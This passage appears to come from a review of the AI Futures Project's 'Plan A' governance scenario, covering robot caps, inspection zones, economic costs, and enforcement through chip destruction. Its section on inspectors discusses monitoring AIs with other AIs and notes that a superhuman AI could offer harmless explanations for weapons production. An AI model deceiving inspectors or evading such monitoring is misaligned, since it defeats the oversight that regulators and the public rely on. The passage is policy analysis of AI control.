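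From a base of 80 million robots in 2032, annual doubling would leave inspectors with 640 million to oversee by 2035, while fourfold annual growth would leave them with more than 5 billion. The fourfold rate is the better one to use for robots because it comes from the scenario itself.

### Which parts has anyone tried?

Governments have used cap-and-trade for air pollution for decades, and international inspectors have long checked nuclear sites. Alexander says that something like the proposed licensing of chip sales already exists, but that the monitoring equipment for data centres would need another year or two of work. No country has a zone in which foreign inspectors supervise AI-run factories.

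The AI Futures Project drew on *tabletop exercises*, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on talks with policymakers and AI experts. It also argues that writing out a full scenario tests a plan, because a plan that sounds sensible in summary often proves contradictory in detail, and says that it had to drop several ideas for this reason. Writing a scenario can expose contradictions, but it can't show whether an inspector would notice a hidden workshop. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post that lists remaining work, Larsen (2026) writes that the group has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

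### Counting robots and sharing them out

The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the agreement to negotiate, partly because countries would argue about what counts as a robot. They could disagree about the milling machine at Plant 1, which loads and cuts metal by itself but is bolted to the floor, or about a robot cart, which moves but can't make anything. If each robot needs a $200,000 permit, companies will build one machine with eight arms instead of four machines with two arms each. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to move away from human shapes anyway, because other designs are more efficient. Regulators could cap something easier to measure, such as the electricity a zone uses, though this would penalise an aluminium smelter more than a robot factory.

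Countries would also argue about how many robots each could have. The reviewer points out that equal limits per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to caps based on the number of robots each country already has. If the United States had 80 million robots for its roughly 340 million people, the same rate would give China about 330 million robots for its 1.4 billion people. Either formula would leave the United States with fewer robots than China, which American negotiators may find hard to accept.

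The reviewer suggests leaving the robot cap out of the main agreement and negotiating it a year or two later. This seems sensible, since a dispute over carts and robot arms could otherwise delay the monitoring of data centres. But the reviewer also expects a large loss of jobs by about 2031, so a cap in 2032 might come too late to soften it.

### What the limits would cost

Critics object that the restrictions would make everyone poorer. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks to get the benefits. Alexander argues that growth under the plan, though slowed, would still be faster than most optimists expect, with a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050.

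This reply works only if the forecasts behind it are right. The reviewer expects growth of 30 to 60 per cent a year under weaker restrictions, but Krier doubts that the economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032. If growth is much slower, the cap would do little harm, because nobody would reach it. The zones would still force factories to move and admit inspectors however few robots there were, so sceptics have a better case against the zones than against the cap. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic writer's survey of responses, concedes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose the whole plan.

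Krier's other main objection is that Plan A would create the tools for state repression, with checks designed to catch countries that break the agreement, not governments that abuse it. The AI Futures Project answers that the US government can already see into data centres and take control of companies in an emergency, and that publishing the evidence would spread power more widely. This answer is stronger for data centres than for factories. A government that decides how many machines every manufacturer may run would gain a new power, and would keep it even if it published its decisions.

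### Can inspectors follow an AI that knows more than they do?

An advantage of capping the number of robots is that an inspector can count them without understanding the AI that directs them. But the inspector can't tell from a count whether a thousand robots make pumps or parts for weapons, and an AI that is better than any engineer at designing factories could give a harmless explanation for almost any machine.

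The AI Futures Project mainly proposes limiting the AIs' abilities. In its scenario, these stop rising around 2035, at about the level of the best human experts. The AIs stay in guarded data centres, where other AIs monitor them and people investigate the warnings. Alexander admits that these measures wouldn't control a superintelligence. Even the permitted AIs would outnumber the inspectors by millions to one, so other AIs would do nearly all the monitoring.

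Using AIs from several countries should reduce shared blind spots, but the plan would also make every company's research public, so their methods may converge. The reviewer is only about 70 per cent confident that the plan would produce varied AIs. The scenario also relies on lie detectors for AIs, but these become reliable only in 2037, five years after the robot cap. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, expects people who work with AIs on AI safety to settle on wrong answers. He prefers Plan S, the scenario's name for an almost complete halt.

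### What happens if a country breaks the agreement?

If the agreement were breached in a data centre, either country could remotely halt the computing there. If the whole agreement collapsed, Plan A relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's AI chips, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The review also mentions provisions for bombing robots or making them self-destruct, and raises the question of how reliable these would be. A cap on robots supports the threat to destroy chips, because a country with fewer robots would take longer to rebuild its chip factories.

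A self-destruct command would be dangerous. It would have to reach millions of robots at once, so an intruder who gained access to it could wreck a country's industry in minutes. A software error might do the same. A robot that destroys itself while carrying molten metal or feeding a chemical reactor could also cause an accident. A command to enter a safe state and lock would be less risky, but the country that owned the robots might find a way to unlock them.

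Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, worries about the computing power and robots the plan would leave behind if it failed. The agreement lets computing power keep growing for years while holding back the AIs' abilities. If it collapsed in 2036, companies could use all that computing power at once, and AI might advance much faster than if nobody had signed anything. The same would apply to the robots already in the zones. The AI Futures Project's answer is again the threat to destroy the chips. Davidson adds that people would by then know more about making AI safe, which could offset the greater speed.

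Past agreements give some reason to plan for a collapse. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. He concludes that the participants should finish what they need to do within a decade or two. For the zones, each country should therefore know in advance how to stop its own factories safely without help from the other side's inspectors or the AI that runs the factories.
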